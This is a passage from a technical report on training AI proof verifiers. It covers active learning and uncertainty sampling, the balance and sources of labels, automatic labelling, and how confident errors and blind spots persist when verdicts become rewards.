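The extra labels were mostly of flawed proofs, so the verifier learned to reject more proofs, both valid and flawed, and its overall score fell. Adding the repaired proofs raised the score by 12.7 points. The test set is small, but a change this large is unlikely to be chance. The result suggests checking the balance of valid and flawed cases before blaming the selection method for a disappointing round.

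A team can label a fixed number of the least consistent cases each round, instead of raising the uncertainty threshold between stages as Wu and colleagues did. If the consistency score of the last case chosen rises from 0.3 to 0.6 over two rounds on the same pool, the verifier's runs agree with each other more often. This comparison works only if the number of runs and the sampling randomness stay the same.

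### Adding solutions from newer models

Wu and colleagues do not describe adding to OPV's pool after the first round. Leaving the pool unchanged is a risk for any verifier that will judge newer models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, cites a verifier whose true negative rate fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the solutions got stronger.

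Stronger models also fail in different ways. Kong and colleagues sorted the failed proofs of two models by their main error. Strategic errors, such as misreading the problem or trying to prove the wrong thing, made up 44% of GPT-5.5's failures but only 27% of those of the weaker Intern-S2-Preview. Faulty reasoning steps made up 28% of GPT-5.5's failures and 46% of Intern-S2-Preview's. A verifier trained on the weaker model's proofs would get less practice with strategic errors, the most common kind in the stronger model's failures.

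*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) measured this kind of shift for a code verifier, keeping the programming tasks the same and changing only where the errors came from.

| Source of the incorrect code | Rejected by the verifier |
|---|---|
| Artificial errors of kinds used in training | 91% |
| Artificial errors of new kinds | 84% |
| Variants from a generator left out of training | 79% |
| Natural mistakes by independent systems | 74% |

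The verifier still caught most of the unfamiliar errors, so it had learned something general, but it missed nearly three times as many natural mistakes as familiar ones.

A varied pool of proofs helps from the start. Yang and colleagues found that using fewer models to write the proofs lowered their smallest verifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 74.1%. However, the verifier trained on the less varied pool had only 39% of the training data, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

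Replacing the old solutions with new ones can also leave the verifier with too few failures to learn from. If a new model solves 98% of the problems in a pool, 1,000 of its solutions contain only about 20 failures. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) describes this as a "refresh trap". In an experiment with language models and heart-tracing (ECG) data, a verifier retrained on a stronger model's outputs, labelled by outcome, became worse at recognising the original model's failures in every comparison. Adding the original failures back to the training data prevented almost all of this loss.

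A team should therefore add new solutions and keep the old flawed ones. It also needs harder problems, so that new models still produce enough flawed solutions to learn from. On AdvancedMathBench, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting scored 64.5% on undergraduate problems and 48.9% on problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, so a leading model of mid-2026 still writes many flawed proofs on problems like these.

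### The DeepSeekMath-V2 cycle

For DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues built the supply of new solutions into the loop itself. The model that writes proofs (the prover) improves along with the verifier:

1. Train the verifier on labelled proofs.
2. Start the prover from the verifier's checkpoint and train it with the verifier's scores as the reward.
3. Collect new proofs from the improved prover. Some contain errors that the verifier misses in a single attempt.
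4. Label these proofs and use them to train the verifier in the next iteration.

The prover starts from the verifier's checkpoint, which gives it some skill at judging proofs, and its reward preserves that skill. After writing a proof, the prover has to assess it. The proof's score makes up 76% of the reward and the quality of the self-assessment makes up 24%, so the prover gets a higher reward for admitting a fault than for hiding it.

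Each iteration produces a verifier and a prover with different training. The team then uses rejection fine-tuning to combine their skills in one checkpoint. The next verifier starts from that checkpoint, so it also has the mathematics that the prover learned by writing proofs. OPV's loop has no such step because its policy models do not learn from the verifier.

This design continues from the previous iteration, whereas Wolf and colleagues would restart. The results on competition problems suggest that this worked, but Shao and colleagues do not compare it with restarting from the original model, so it is unclear how much the merged checkpoint contributed.

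### Labelling new proofs automatically

At first the team used the verifier to help experts label the new proofs, by generating several analyses of each one and showing them the possible faults. It then noticed that checking whether a reported fault is real is easier than finding one, and automated the whole process with a rule that has three adjustable numbers, *n*, *m* and *k*:

1. The verifier writes *n* independent analyses of a proof, each with a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.
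2. Each analysis that reports a fault gets *m* reviews, which judge whether the fault exists. A majority of the reviews must confirm the analysis for it to count as valid.
3. If at least *k* of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the proof gets a 1. Any other proof goes to an expert or is discarded.

Suppose *n* is 8, *m* is 5 and *k* is 2. Two analyses score a proof 0 and the other six score it 1. If the reviews confirm both zeros, the label is 0. If they confirm neither, the label is 1. If they confirm only one, the proof is unresolved.

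In the last two iterations, when this procedure replaced the experts, the unresolved proofs presumably went in the bin.

The main danger of automatic labels is that the verifier may learn its own mistakes. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) describes an image-generation verifier that was retrained over five rounds on new images it had labelled itself. Each retraining briefly improved its agreement with a panel of outside judges, but the peak correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.19.

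Shao and colleagues' rule is much more careful than that, because each label depends on many analyses and a separate set of reviews. Its labels also held up in checks against expert judgement. But all the analyses and reviews come from closely related models, so a proof with an error that none of them can detect gets a perfect score. Where available, labels from an outside source, such as the Lean proof checker that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used, do not have this weakness.

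### What is lost with the unresolved proofs

A short calculation gives an idea of which proofs the rule leaves unresolved. Take a flawed proof, 16 analyses and a requirement of three confirmations. Assume that each analysis has the same independent chance of finding the flaw, that they all give it the same score, and that the reviews are always right. (These settings are invented.)

| Chance that one analysis finds the flaw | Correctly labelled as flawed | Unresolved | Wrongly labelled as perfect |
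|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 65% | 32% | 3% |
| 10% | 21% | 60% | 19% |
| 5% | 4% | 52% | 44% |

The rule labels proofs with obvious flaws almost perfectly but leaves many with subtle flaws unresolved. Discarding the unresolved proofs removes the ones the verifier would learn most from and makes the remaining labels less accurate for subtle flaws. When the chance of finding a flaw is 5%, the rule labels about half of the proofs, and more than nine in ten of those labels are wrong.

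Running 64 analyses instead of 16 would greatly increase the share of proofs the rule labels correctly, to 96% in the 10% row and 63% in the 5% row. More analyses don't help if the verifier can never find the flaw.

Yang and colleagues' data shows a similar loss in practice. They asked three models for a total of five verdicts on each proof and kept the proof only if all five agreed. They then grouped the remaining proofs by problem source, writing model and writing method, had people check a sample from each group, and dropped any group where the models' labels were wrong too often. This took less than 100 hours of human work, compared with an estimated 1,200 for labelling everything by hand.

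The checks removed 12 of the 30 groups. In 11 of the 30, a model had filled in missing steps of a correct proof, which tends to produce subtle errors like those people make. Seven of those 11 failed the checks, compared with 5 of the other 19. Dropping the failed groups was reasonable because their labels were unreliable, but it left the verifier with fewer examples of errors that are hard to see.

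Sending unresolved proofs to experts avoids much of this loss. It also amounts to uncertainty sampling, since these are the proofs that the verifier's own analyses and reviews fail to resolve.

### When to stop

In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, most methods gained little after the third round. This is weak evidence for a general limit, because the models were tiny and each round added labels for only 1,000 prompts. OPV was still improving in its last stage, and a team that stopped as soon as a round brought no gain would have missed all of OPV's progress.

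Test sets also need to be large enough to detect a gain. If a verifier is about 70% accurate, the standard error of its measured accuracy is about 1 point on OPV-Bench's 2,200 solutions, but more than 3 points on a set of 200. With the smaller set, a team could easily mistake a useful round for a failure, or the reverse.

If a round brings no improvement, the new labels may have been lopsided, they may have yielded too few usable written checks, or the selected cases may not have matched the verifier's weaknesses. If checks rule out these causes and the next round also brings no improvement, the money is probably better spent on harder problems or a stronger base model.

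Having few uncertain cases left is not a good reason to stop the loop, because a verifier that accepted every solution, right or wrong, in every run would have none.

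## Whether choosing uncertain cases saves labels

OPV improved over its rounds of labelling, but it might have improved just as much if the experts had read randomly chosen solutions. Wu and colleagues argue that random selection wastes expert time on cases the verifier already handles well. That is plausible, but other teams that tested the idea got mixed results.

### What a fair test needs

In a fair test, a team trains two verifiers from the same starting model with the same method. It uses the selection rule to pick cases for one verifier and picks cases at random from the same pool for the other. The same labeller labels an equal number of cases for each. The team then compares the verifiers on a test set that it did not use to tune the rule, and repeats the experiment a few times because results vary by chance between training runs.

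The main text of the OPV paper reports no such control. Its comparisons with earlier stages and other models can't isolate the effect of the selection, because the number of labels or the training also differed.

### The strongest result for process verifiers

Duan and colleagues came closer with ActPRM, the verifier that measures its uncertainty with many small prediction heads. ActPRM went through a pool of 100,000 solutions in batches, and QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, labelled only those on which ActPRM's predictions were uncertain. With half the labels, ActPRM reached an F1 of 0.673 on ProcessBench, the same as a verifier trained on all 100,000. A verifier trained on the same number of randomly chosen solutions scored 3.3 points lower. By the end of the pool, ActPRM had used 62.5% of the labels and scored 0.680.

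The team took the random control's score from the halfway point of the full-data run rather than from a separate run, reasoning that the first half of a shuffled dataset is a random half. But a run at its halfway point hasn't finished training, and ActPRM was further through its own run when it had used the same number of labels. If the learning rate fell during training, as it usually does, this difference favoured ActPRM. The team also chose ActPRM's two uncertainty thresholds by comparing the ProcessBench scores of 12 combinations. Most results across those combinations still beat random choice, so tuning can't explain ActPRM's whole lead.

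The second ActPRM experiment is closer to a fair test. The researchers took 256,000 solutions at random from a pool of about a million, and another 256,000 at random from those in the pool that ActPRM had flagged as uncertain. QwQ-32B labelled both sets, and the researchers trained a verifier on each, starting from the same checkpoint. The verifier trained on uncertain cases did consistently better on ProcessBench. ActPRM flags 53% of the pool, so about 136,000 of the randomly chosen cases were uncertain too. A stricter rule for flagging cases would make the two sets differ more. That could increase the gain, or it could fill the training set with borderline cases.

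Duan and colleagues also report that ActPRM beat two rival verifiers at an estimated 20% and 6% of their annotation costs. Those rivals used different data and labelling methods from ActPRM, so the savings can't be credited to choosing uncertain cases.

The main limit on all these results is that the labels came from a model, QwQ-32B. It scores 0.816 on ProcessBench, well above any verifier trained on its labels, so those labels were good enough for that kind of solution. On OPV-Bench, where the errors are subtler, it judges validity correctly only 70.9% of the time without a reference answer. It also labels every case it gets, whereas a panel of experts discards some cases because its members disagree. ActPRM is therefore good evidence that selection can save model labels on fairly easy mathematics, but weaker evidence that it can save expert labels on hard proofs.

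### Showing labellers convincing mistakes

Lightman and colleagues had tried a different kind of selection two years earlier. They mostly gave labellers "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current verifier rated highly but whose final answer was wrong. Apart from occasional grading mistakes, the verifier must have missed at least one error in each of these, so a label was sure to correct something. This is nearly the opposite of uncertainty sampling, because it selects cases where the verifier is confident and wrong. It requires a known final answer, so it can't be used for most proofs.

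Human labels were too expensive to compare training with and without selection, so the team tested the idea on small models, using its largest verifier to supply the labels. A small selector model, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of the solutions chosen for labelling, 80% were the most convincing wrong ones, and 20% were the most convincing of the rest, right or wrong. The team fitted lines to the results with and without selection and estimated that selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful. The result for the largest selected set, with 200 solutions per problem, fell slightly below the fitted line. The team's best explanation is that choosing a fifth of the available solutions left too little variety for selection to help as much.

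The experiment did not support repeated rounds. Besides the instability mentioned earlier, retraining the selector as labels came in produced verifiers no better than those from a selector trained once. The team still expected some form of retraining to help but said it had no concrete evidence.

### No gain on human preferences

The clearest negative result comes from Gleave and Irving (2022), *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They trained a model on real human judgements to predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post people would prefer. At each step they drew 16 unlabelled pairs at random and obtained the label of the one that seemed most informative, until they had 4,096 labels. They tried choosing pairs by plain uncertainty and by two rules based on an ensemble, a group of models trained on different samples of the data. Over five runs, none of the three methods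 significantly outperformed random choice.

Part of the explanation may be that some pairs of summaries are borderline cases, and the model learns little from one more label on them. The ensemble should have avoided this problem because it measured only disagreement between models, but that disagreement predicted its errors poorly. In a separate test with known label probabilities, the correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36. Gleave and Irving suspect that their models were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model.

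That suspicion can't be the full explanation, because ActPRM's heads have even more in common and selection still worked. The difference in tasks is a likelier explanation. There is usually a definite answer to whether a step in a school-level calculation is correct, but often not to which summary is better. Expert proof checking falls in between, since experts agree more readily about false statements than about gaps.

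*ActiveUltraFeedback*, a later project on preference labels, provides similar evidence. Its two new selection rules favour pairs of answers with a large predicted difference in quality, where the better answer should be relatively clear. *ActiveUltraFeedback* matched or beat fixed selection methods with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data.

### Buying answers for problem solvers

Three papers from 2026 study which problems to label in RLVR, but they train models to solve mathematics problems, not to verify solutions. Each label is the correct final answer to a problem, which an expert can usually supply faster and more reliably than a judgement on a whole solution. The results are therefore indirect evidence about verifiers.

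Yi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn More with Less*, trained models on 30% of the available questions. They tried choosing that share once, before training, and choosing it afresh within each batch. Their measures included entropy and perplexity, which is high when a model finds its own text improbable. These are the MATH scores for a model with 7 billion parameters:

| How the 30% was chosen | Fixed before training | Chosen in each batch |
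|---|---|---|
| At random | 70.8 | 68.2 |
| Highest perplexity | 71.0 | 72.1 |
| Highest entropy | 70.3 | 71.8 |
| The team's own measure | 72.1 | 72.9 |
| No selection (all data) | 73.2 | 73.2 |

Perplexity and entropy beat random choice by 0.7 to 4.0 points on all three models and both datasets when the team chose cases batch by batch. Part of that lead arises because random choice usually did worse batch by batch than with a fixed subset. Against the better of the two random results, the lead is 0.3 to 2.5 points. The team concludes that classic uncertainty rules fail to beat random choice, but its results support this only for subsets fixed in advance.

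The team's own measure came close to the full-data result, and sometimes slightly beat it, but it doesn't save labels. It favours questions on which the model's improbable answers tend to be wrong, and finding those questions requires knowing the correct answer to every candidate question. The 30% is therefore a saving only in training data.

*Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) does choose questions before anyone has answered them. It labels 29.3% of about 14,000 questions and trains on the model's own majority answer for the rest. Its new measure counts "pivots", the points where the model abandons a line of reasoning and starts another, which it detects from the model's internal attention patterns. The table gives average scores when the model trained on all the questions:

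| How the labelled 29.3% was chosen | Six mathematics tests | Three general tests |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 46.3 | 60.4 |
| Lowest consistency | 47.0 | 59.7 |
| Highest entropy | 47.6 | 62.6 |
| Most pivots | 48.9 | 64.0 |
| No selection (all labelled) | 49.2 | 64.3 |

Consistency between repeated answers is the measure most like OPV's. It did 0.7 points better than random choice in mathematics and 0.7 points worse outside mathematics, so it hardly justified the extra computing. Counting pivots worked much better. Training on 4,136 labels chosen this way gave a mathematics score of 48.9, compared with 47.7 for 8,272 random labels.

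*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar mixture, with true labels for 20% of the questions and majority answers for the rest. Choosing the highest-entropy questions for true labels did worse than random choice on two of three models, averaging 22.5 against 22.9 and 31.5 against 32.2, but better on the largest, with 36.9 against 35.5. This is a poor test of selection, because training with no true labels did about as well as random choice, averaging 23.2, 32.0 and 36.5. Wrong majority answers damaged the training so badly that the true labels had little effect, whichever questions received them.

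The paper's own method, CARE, scored 25.7, 37.1 and 43.6. It trains small classifiers to predict which majority answers are wrong and which corrections would matter most. It also discards questions whose majority answers look unreliable if the labeling budget can't cover them. Some of its gain must come from discarding bad data, so its scores don't isolate the benefit of choosing which questions to label.

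Wang and colleagues usefully define a label's value as the distance between the outputs' advantages under the true label and their advantages under the majority answer. Suppose eight outputs split between two answers. If the majority is right, the label changes nothing and the distance is zero. If the majority is wrong, every advantage changes sign and the distance is √32, or about 5.7, whether the split was 5 to 3 or 7 to 1. If all eight agree on a wrong answer, the distance is zero again, because a group with identical answers gives no training signal under either label.

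The same arithmetic applies to a verifier with two possible verdicts and a right-or-wrong reward. Choosing uncertain cases helps because a 5–3 majority is wrong more often than a 7–1 majority, not because correcting a wrong 5–3 majority teaches the verifier more. A selection rule should therefore work only as well as its uncertainty score predicts errors.

### Many cheap labels or a few human ones

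Choosing labels carefully also has to compete with buying far more of them from a model. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, compared the two on German TikTok comments, training small language models to recognise hostility towards immigrants. Crowdworkers labelled 3,800 comments for training at a cost of $316. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, labelled the whole pool for $28, which gave 24,774 training labels. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hostile and other comments, measured against separate human labels:

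| Model trained | 3,800 human labels ($316) | 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels ($4) | 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels ($28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernGBERT | 72.6 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| gbert-base | 73.5 | 73.6 | 75.9 |
| xlm-r-base | 72.5 | 72.4 | 75.2 |
| german-bert | 74.0 | 73.6 | 71.8 |

The larger set of model labels gave higher scores on three of the four models, and active learning did not make up the difference. Having people label 530 comments chosen by entropy cost $44, more than all the GPT-5.2 labels, and gave scores of only 70.3 to 71.4. Choosing by entropy was also not reliably better than choosing at random. With human labels, entropy finished 0.2 to 2.6 points ahead, but with GPT-5.2 labels it tied on one model and finished 2.6 points behind on another.

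Model labels would save even more money per label on proofs, where three ten-minute expert readings cost $30 at $60 an hour, compared with 8 cents for a crowdworker's label. Getting accurate enough labels from a model would be harder. GPT-5.2's labels were about as useful as the same number of crowdworkers' labels, so the team could buy more without giving up quality. But the crowdworkers were not specialists, and they agreed with one another only moderately.

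Something similar may hold for university exercises with reference solutions, where the model labels that Fang and colleagues collected were close to the experts' labels. It probably doesn't hold for the hardest proofs, since even GPT-5.5 accepted more than a quarter of the invalid ones in Kong and colleagues' tests. More labels don't help if the labeller misses the same kind of gap every time.

In the TikTok study, models trained on model labels were also more often highly confident when they were wrong. Confidence was above 90% in 11–30% of mistakes after training on the full set of GPT-5.2 labels, compared with 2–14% after training on human labels. A team that first trains a verifier on model labels and then sends its uncertain cases to experts might therefore find fewer of the verifier's mistakes.

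### Why the results differ

One likely reason is how much of the pool is redundant. *Smart Picks in the Dark* found that the model already gave consistent, correct answers to more than 67% of the questions that random choice would have picked. If labelling those questions adds nothing and the other labels are equally useful, skipping them makes the average label three times as useful. Selecting uncertain cases helps little when few cases are redundant. Hakimi and colleagues had already used a model to cut 277,902 comments down to 25,974 about immigration, which may be why selection added so little afterwards. A team that removes trivial problems from its pool should compare its selection rule with random choice from the remaining problems, because beating random choice from the raw pool might only show that the filter works.

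Label noise makes choosing uncertain cases less effective, and summaries have many more borderline cases than arithmetic does. QwQ-32B applied one standard throughout, which probably helped ActPRM. A group of experts following loosely written rules would be closer to the situation in Gleave and Irving.

The verifier's starting skill should matter too. A verifier that can't follow the mathematics may be uncertain about everything, or confident for bad reasons, and its scores are then a poor guide to which labels it needs. None of these experiments varies starting skill alone. But the same measures worked better when Yi and colleagues used the current model to choose each batch than when they used the untrained model to choose everything in advance. This suggests that skill matters, and it favors choosing labels over several rounds. Lightman and colleagues' retraining was unsuccessful, though,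 so several rounds may not help.

The choice of uncertainty measure may matter most. On the same mathematics questions with the same number of labels, consistency beat random choice by 0.7 points, entropy by 1.3 and pivots by 2.6. *Smart Picks in the Dark* also sorted questions into five groups by entropy and found that the model solved the most uncertain group more often than the next most uncertain group. A rule that takes only the most uncertain cases, as OPV's first stage did using its own score, could therefore pick worse cases than a less extreme rule.

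### Expert hours and computing time

Studies count the labels a selection rule saves, which can overstate how much expert time it saves. Uncertain solutions probably take longer to read, and experts disagree about more of them. In a hypothetical project, each expert takes 10 minutes to read a random case and 15 minutes to read an uncertain one, and a three-expert rule discards 15% of random cases and 35% of uncertain ones. Getting 1,000 usable labels from random cases would take 588 expert hours, and getting 500 from uncertain cases would take 577. A selection rule that halved the number of labels needed would therefore save almost no expert time.

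Running the verifier over the pool also costs money. The table assumes eight checks per solution, 4,000 tokens per check, and a rented processor that costs $2 an hour and generates 2,000 tokens a second.

| Solutions scored | Written checks | Processor hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 800,000 | 440 | $900 |
| 674,000, as in OPV's data-cleaning test | 5.4 million | 3,000 | $6,000 |
| 10 million, roughly OPV's whole pool | 80 million | 44,000 | $89,000 |

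Under the earlier budget, 5,000 cases with three readings each cost $150,000. If selection reduced the number of cases from 10,000 to 5,000 at the same cost per case, it would save $150,000. Scoring the whole pool would use more than half of that saving in a single round. Scoring a random 100,000 cases would use less than 1% of it and still let the team pick the least consistent 5%.

When a model supplies the labels instead of an expert, it makes no sense to run eight written checks to decide whether to request one more from a model of similar size. ActPRM avoids this problem because it chooses cases without writing checks.

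A project like OPV could run the missing control on its own pool at little extra cost, because the final verifier can train on both the random and the uncertain cases. In the first round, experts could label 1,000 of each, and the project could record the hours spent on each set and train a separate verifier on each. On a test set the size of OPV-Bench, a lead of 3.3 points would be large enough to detect, while a lead of one point could easily be chance.

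## How a verifier stays wrong on cases it never asked about

Uncertainty sampling works only when the verifier is uncertain about the cases it gets wrong. If it is confident in a wrong answer, experts are unlikely to see the case, so retraining has no label to correct the mistake with. Retraining can also make the verifier worse on cases that nobody labelled.

### Confident errors

A verifier's repeated runs differ in wording and in which steps they check most closely, but they all come from the same trained model. If that model has wrongly learned that every bounded sequence converges, each run will accept a proof that relies on this claim, and the consistency score will be a perfect 1.

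Kong and colleagues tested their fully trained verifier on 94 held-out proofs, checking each one eight times. A single check missed 23% of the flawed proofs. All eight checks missed 15% of them, compared with about 1 in 130,000 if the checks had made mistakes independently. Roughly two-thirds of the wrong acceptances therefore came from proofs that the verifier accepted every time. Those proofs would not have been chosen for labelling under any measure of disagreement between verdicts.

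Agreement between sampled answers is still useful evidence. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested a small Apple model that runs on users' devices and answers questions instead of checking solutions. Its stated confidence averaged about 99%, whether it was right or wrong. When the team sampled several answers to each question and discarded the questions on which they disagreed, accuracy rose from 43% to 83%, which left 17% of the remaining answers wrong.

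Asking several other models helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which nine leading models, acting as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

In the earlier example of a 5,000-label round under OPV's thresholds, only 500 labels went to solutions the verifier accepted. Fang and colleagues found that 7.5% of unanimously accepted solutions were flawed. At that rate, experts would find about 38 confident errors. But a type of error that occurs in one accepted solution in a thousand would have only a 39% chance of appearing in the sample of 500.

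### Groups that never get sampled

A verifier can also become confident about a group of cases because its early labels happened to miss that group. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives a small example in which the data lie on a line in four groups, and a classifier must choose one threshold, labelling everything to the left "minus" and everything to the right "plus".

| Group, from left to right | Share of the data | Correct label |
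|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | Minus |
| B | 5% | Plus |
| C | 5% | Minus in the left half, plus in the right half |
| D | 45% | Plus |

The best threshold lies between A and B. It mislabels only the left half of C, for an error rate of 2.5%. Uncertainty sampling usually ends up somewhere else:

1. The learner starts with a few random labels. Since A and D hold 90% of the data, these labels may easily all come from A and D.
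2. The learner puts its threshold midway between them, which is in C.
3. It asks for the label of the point nearest the threshold, which is also in C, and adjusts the threshold slightly.
4. Every later question is about C too, and the threshold settles in the middle of that group.

The final classifier labels C perfectly but gets all of B wrong, for an error rate of 5%. More labels don't help, because the learner classifies B as "minus" with high confidence and so never selects cases from it for labeling. A random sample of 200 labels would include about ten from B and five from the left half of C, which is usually enough to show that the threshold belongs on the other side of B.

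The learner is stuck because every small change to the threshold raises the error rate. Moving the threshold left through C raises the rate from 5% to 7.5%, and the rate drops to 2.5% only after the threshold has passed all of B. *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss* (2018) explains this behaviour more generally. A version of uncertainty sampling that takes cases one at a time works approximately by reducing the number of mistakes in small steps, so it can stop at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

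Dasgupta also describes methods that avoid the trap by requesting a label whenever two classifiers that fit the labels so far disagree. In the example, thresholds between A and D fit the first labels, and some of them disagree about B, so the learner requests a label for B. *Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2021) proves that a modified form of uncertainty sampling reaches the best predictor for linear models. Neither result applies directly to a language model with billions of parameters, because nobody can list all the verifiers that fit the labels so far. ActPRM's prediction heads are a rough substitute, but they share one underlying model and may all be confident about the same neglected group.

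In text classification, researchers call this problem the missed cluster effect. Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen (2007), in *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints*, report that after 100 rounds of active learning on Reuters news stories, about a third of the relevant documents belonged to clusters that the learner had missed. For a category of stories about wars, a classifier trained on all the labels found 77% of the relevant stories, while one trained through 200 rounds of uncertainty sampling found only 54%. Of the stories the second classifier selected, 83% were relevant, so anyone who checked only those would have thought it was working well.

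To fix this, the team collected words typical of the labelled stories and sampled only from unlabelled stories that contained at least one of them. In the war category, this raised the share of relevant stories found to about 69%. The average gain over 43 categories was much smaller, about 5% relative to the original figure, and the rarest categories did not improve.

For a verifier, a missed cluster could be a type of error, such as swapping the order of two limits without justification, and the labels collected so far won't reveal it. *Performance thresholding in practical text classification* (Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen, 2006) found that the bias in actively chosen labels makes it hard to tell whether a classifier has learned a category, and presented evidence that no general and efficient method removes this bias.

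### Labels that are mostly of one kind

Selection can also harm a verifier on valid solutions that no expert has read. Uncertain cases in a pool of hard proofs are often flawed, and a verifier trained on them learns that flaws are common. If selection changes only the proportion of flawed cases, the verifier will learn the wrong odds that a solution is flawed:

$$\text{learned odds}=\text{true odds}\times\frac{s_{\text{train}}/(1-s_{\text{train}})}{s_{\text{pool}}/(1-s_{\text{pool}})}$$

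Here $s_{\text{train}}$ and $s_{\text{pool}}$ are the shares of flawed solutions in the training set and the pool. If 30% of the pool is flawed but 70% of the training set is, the verifier's odds that a solution is flawed rise by a factor of 5.4. A solution with a 20% chance of being flawed then looks 58% likely to be flawed, and the verifier rejects it.

In Kong and colleagues' experiment, the true positive rate (the share of valid proofs the verifier accepts) fell when the team added extra expert labels and recovered only when they added about 1,200 repaired proofs. If about half of the 94 test proofs were valid, the fall was about four proofs, which could be partly chance, and the later rise was about twelve. The 94 proofs may not be typical, because GPT-5.5 accepted only 63.2% of the valid ones, compared with 78.9% of the valid proofs in the full set of 888.

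The repaired proofs may also have given the verifier new blind spots, because they were checked by strong models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 rather than by experts. Both models accepted more than a quarter of the invalid proofs in the team's own benchmark. Suppose 30% of the repairs had failed and a single checker with GPT-5.5's accuracy had screened them all. About 13% of the proofs that passed, or roughly 150 out of 1,200, would still be flawed, and the verifier would learn to accept the errors that the checker missed. Requiring several models to agree would reduce the number of flawed proofs, but errors that all of them miss would remain.

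### Solutions unlike anything in the pool

A selection rule can only choose cases that are in the pool. Wu and colleagues excluded question formats that make guessing easy, so the verifier isn't trained on arguments that are common in those formats, such as ruling out multiple-choice options one by one. OPV's pool also contains only mathematics, so the labels don't measure its accuracy on physics or computer code.

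The models that write solutions will change too, and *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured how this affects a fixed verifier. Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters solved grade-school problems, and GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, judged their solutions without seeing the right answers. It accepted 12% of the smallest model's wrong solutions but 55% of the 14-billion-parameter model's. Larger models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are more convincing. GPT-4o mini accepted wrong solutions from the three largest models at similar rates, so the trend may level off.

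A stronger verifier missed far fewer errors. Among the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to hard competition problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong ones and GPT-4.1 accepted about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all the solutions when only 39% were wrong, so it also rejected about 15% of the correct ones.

Harder problems can also increase wrong rejections. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A team that moves its verifier to harder problems and stronger policy models may therefore see more wrong acceptances and more wrong rejections.

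### Why errors can level off above zero

Rajput and colleagues also simulated a training loop that can't detect some of its errors. Their loop retrains the model that produces the answers, called the student, and leaves the verifier unchanged. Uncertainty sampling retrains the verifier instead, but confident errors stay out of the training data in both loops.

The simulated task is to sort random points into ten categories. Each round works as follows:

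1. The student assigns a category to each of 600 new points.
2. The verifier judges the answers. In a "blind region" that covers 70% of the possible points, it accepts everything. Elsewhere, it accepts an answer only if a strong classifier gives the same one.
3. The loop replaces every rejected answer with the correct one and adds it to the training data.
4. The student trains again from scratch on all the data collected so far.

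Points in the blind region never enter the new training data, because the verifier never rejects them. The table shows results after eight rounds, averaged over 20 repetitions. A "delivered" error is a wrong answer that the verifier accepted.

| Type of loop | Student's error rate | Delivered error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 43.8% | 33.4% |
| Retraining on rejected answers, now corrected | 30.4% | 24.9% |
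| The same, plus accepted answers as if they were correct | 35.6% | 29.6% |
| Perfect verifier, retraining on rejected answers | 28.3% | 0% |

With the imperfect verifier, the delivered error rate fell from 33.4% and levelled off at about 24.9%. Estimating that rate by having the same verifier judge the answers again gave 4.6%. Training the student on accepted answers as if they were all correct made it worse, because they included its own undetected mistakes.

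A short calculation explains why the error levels off. Let $d_t$ be the share of all answers in round *t* that are wrong and rejected, and $b_t$ the share that are wrong and accepted. Retraining removes a fraction *c* of the errors the verifier can detect. The student may also improve on points it never trained on, so each unit of detected error removed also removes γ units of undetected error:

$$d_{t+1}=(1-c)\,d_t,\qquad b_{t+1}=b_t-\gamma\,(d_t-d_{t+1})$$

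As the rounds continue, $d_t$ goes to zero and $b_t$ approaches $b_0-\gamma d_0$. Once the detected errors are gone, nothing is left to reduce the undetected ones. In the simulation, $b_0$ was 33.4%, $d_0$ was 10.3% and γ was about 0.83, which gives a final $b_t$ of 24.9%.

Rajput and colleagues' simulation keeps the blind region out of the training data by design, so some remaining errors are almost inevitable. They therefore conclude only that the mechanism is coherent, not that its effect is large in practice. The simulated region also stayed fixed, whereas a real verifier's blind spots shift as the solutions change.

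The team tried the same loop with real language models but could not get the student to improve, so those experiments don't test the levelling-off. They do show that a verifier's own error estimates can be far too low. In one run, the verifier's estimate of the delivered error rate was about 3% in every round, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%.

### When verdicts become rewards

When a verifier accepts a flawed solution during data cleaning, it lets one bad example through. In reinforcement learning, the same mistake rewards the policy model, which becomes more likely to write similar solutions. The verifier then receives more of them and rewards them again.

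If the verifier's errors are random, the policy model can tolerate many of them. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse this case for GRPO. With a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, a valid solution earns the TPR on average, and an invalid one earns 1 − TNR. The difference is known as Youden's index:

$$J=\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}-1$$

If *p* is the share of the policy model's outputs that are wrong, then training changes it at the rate

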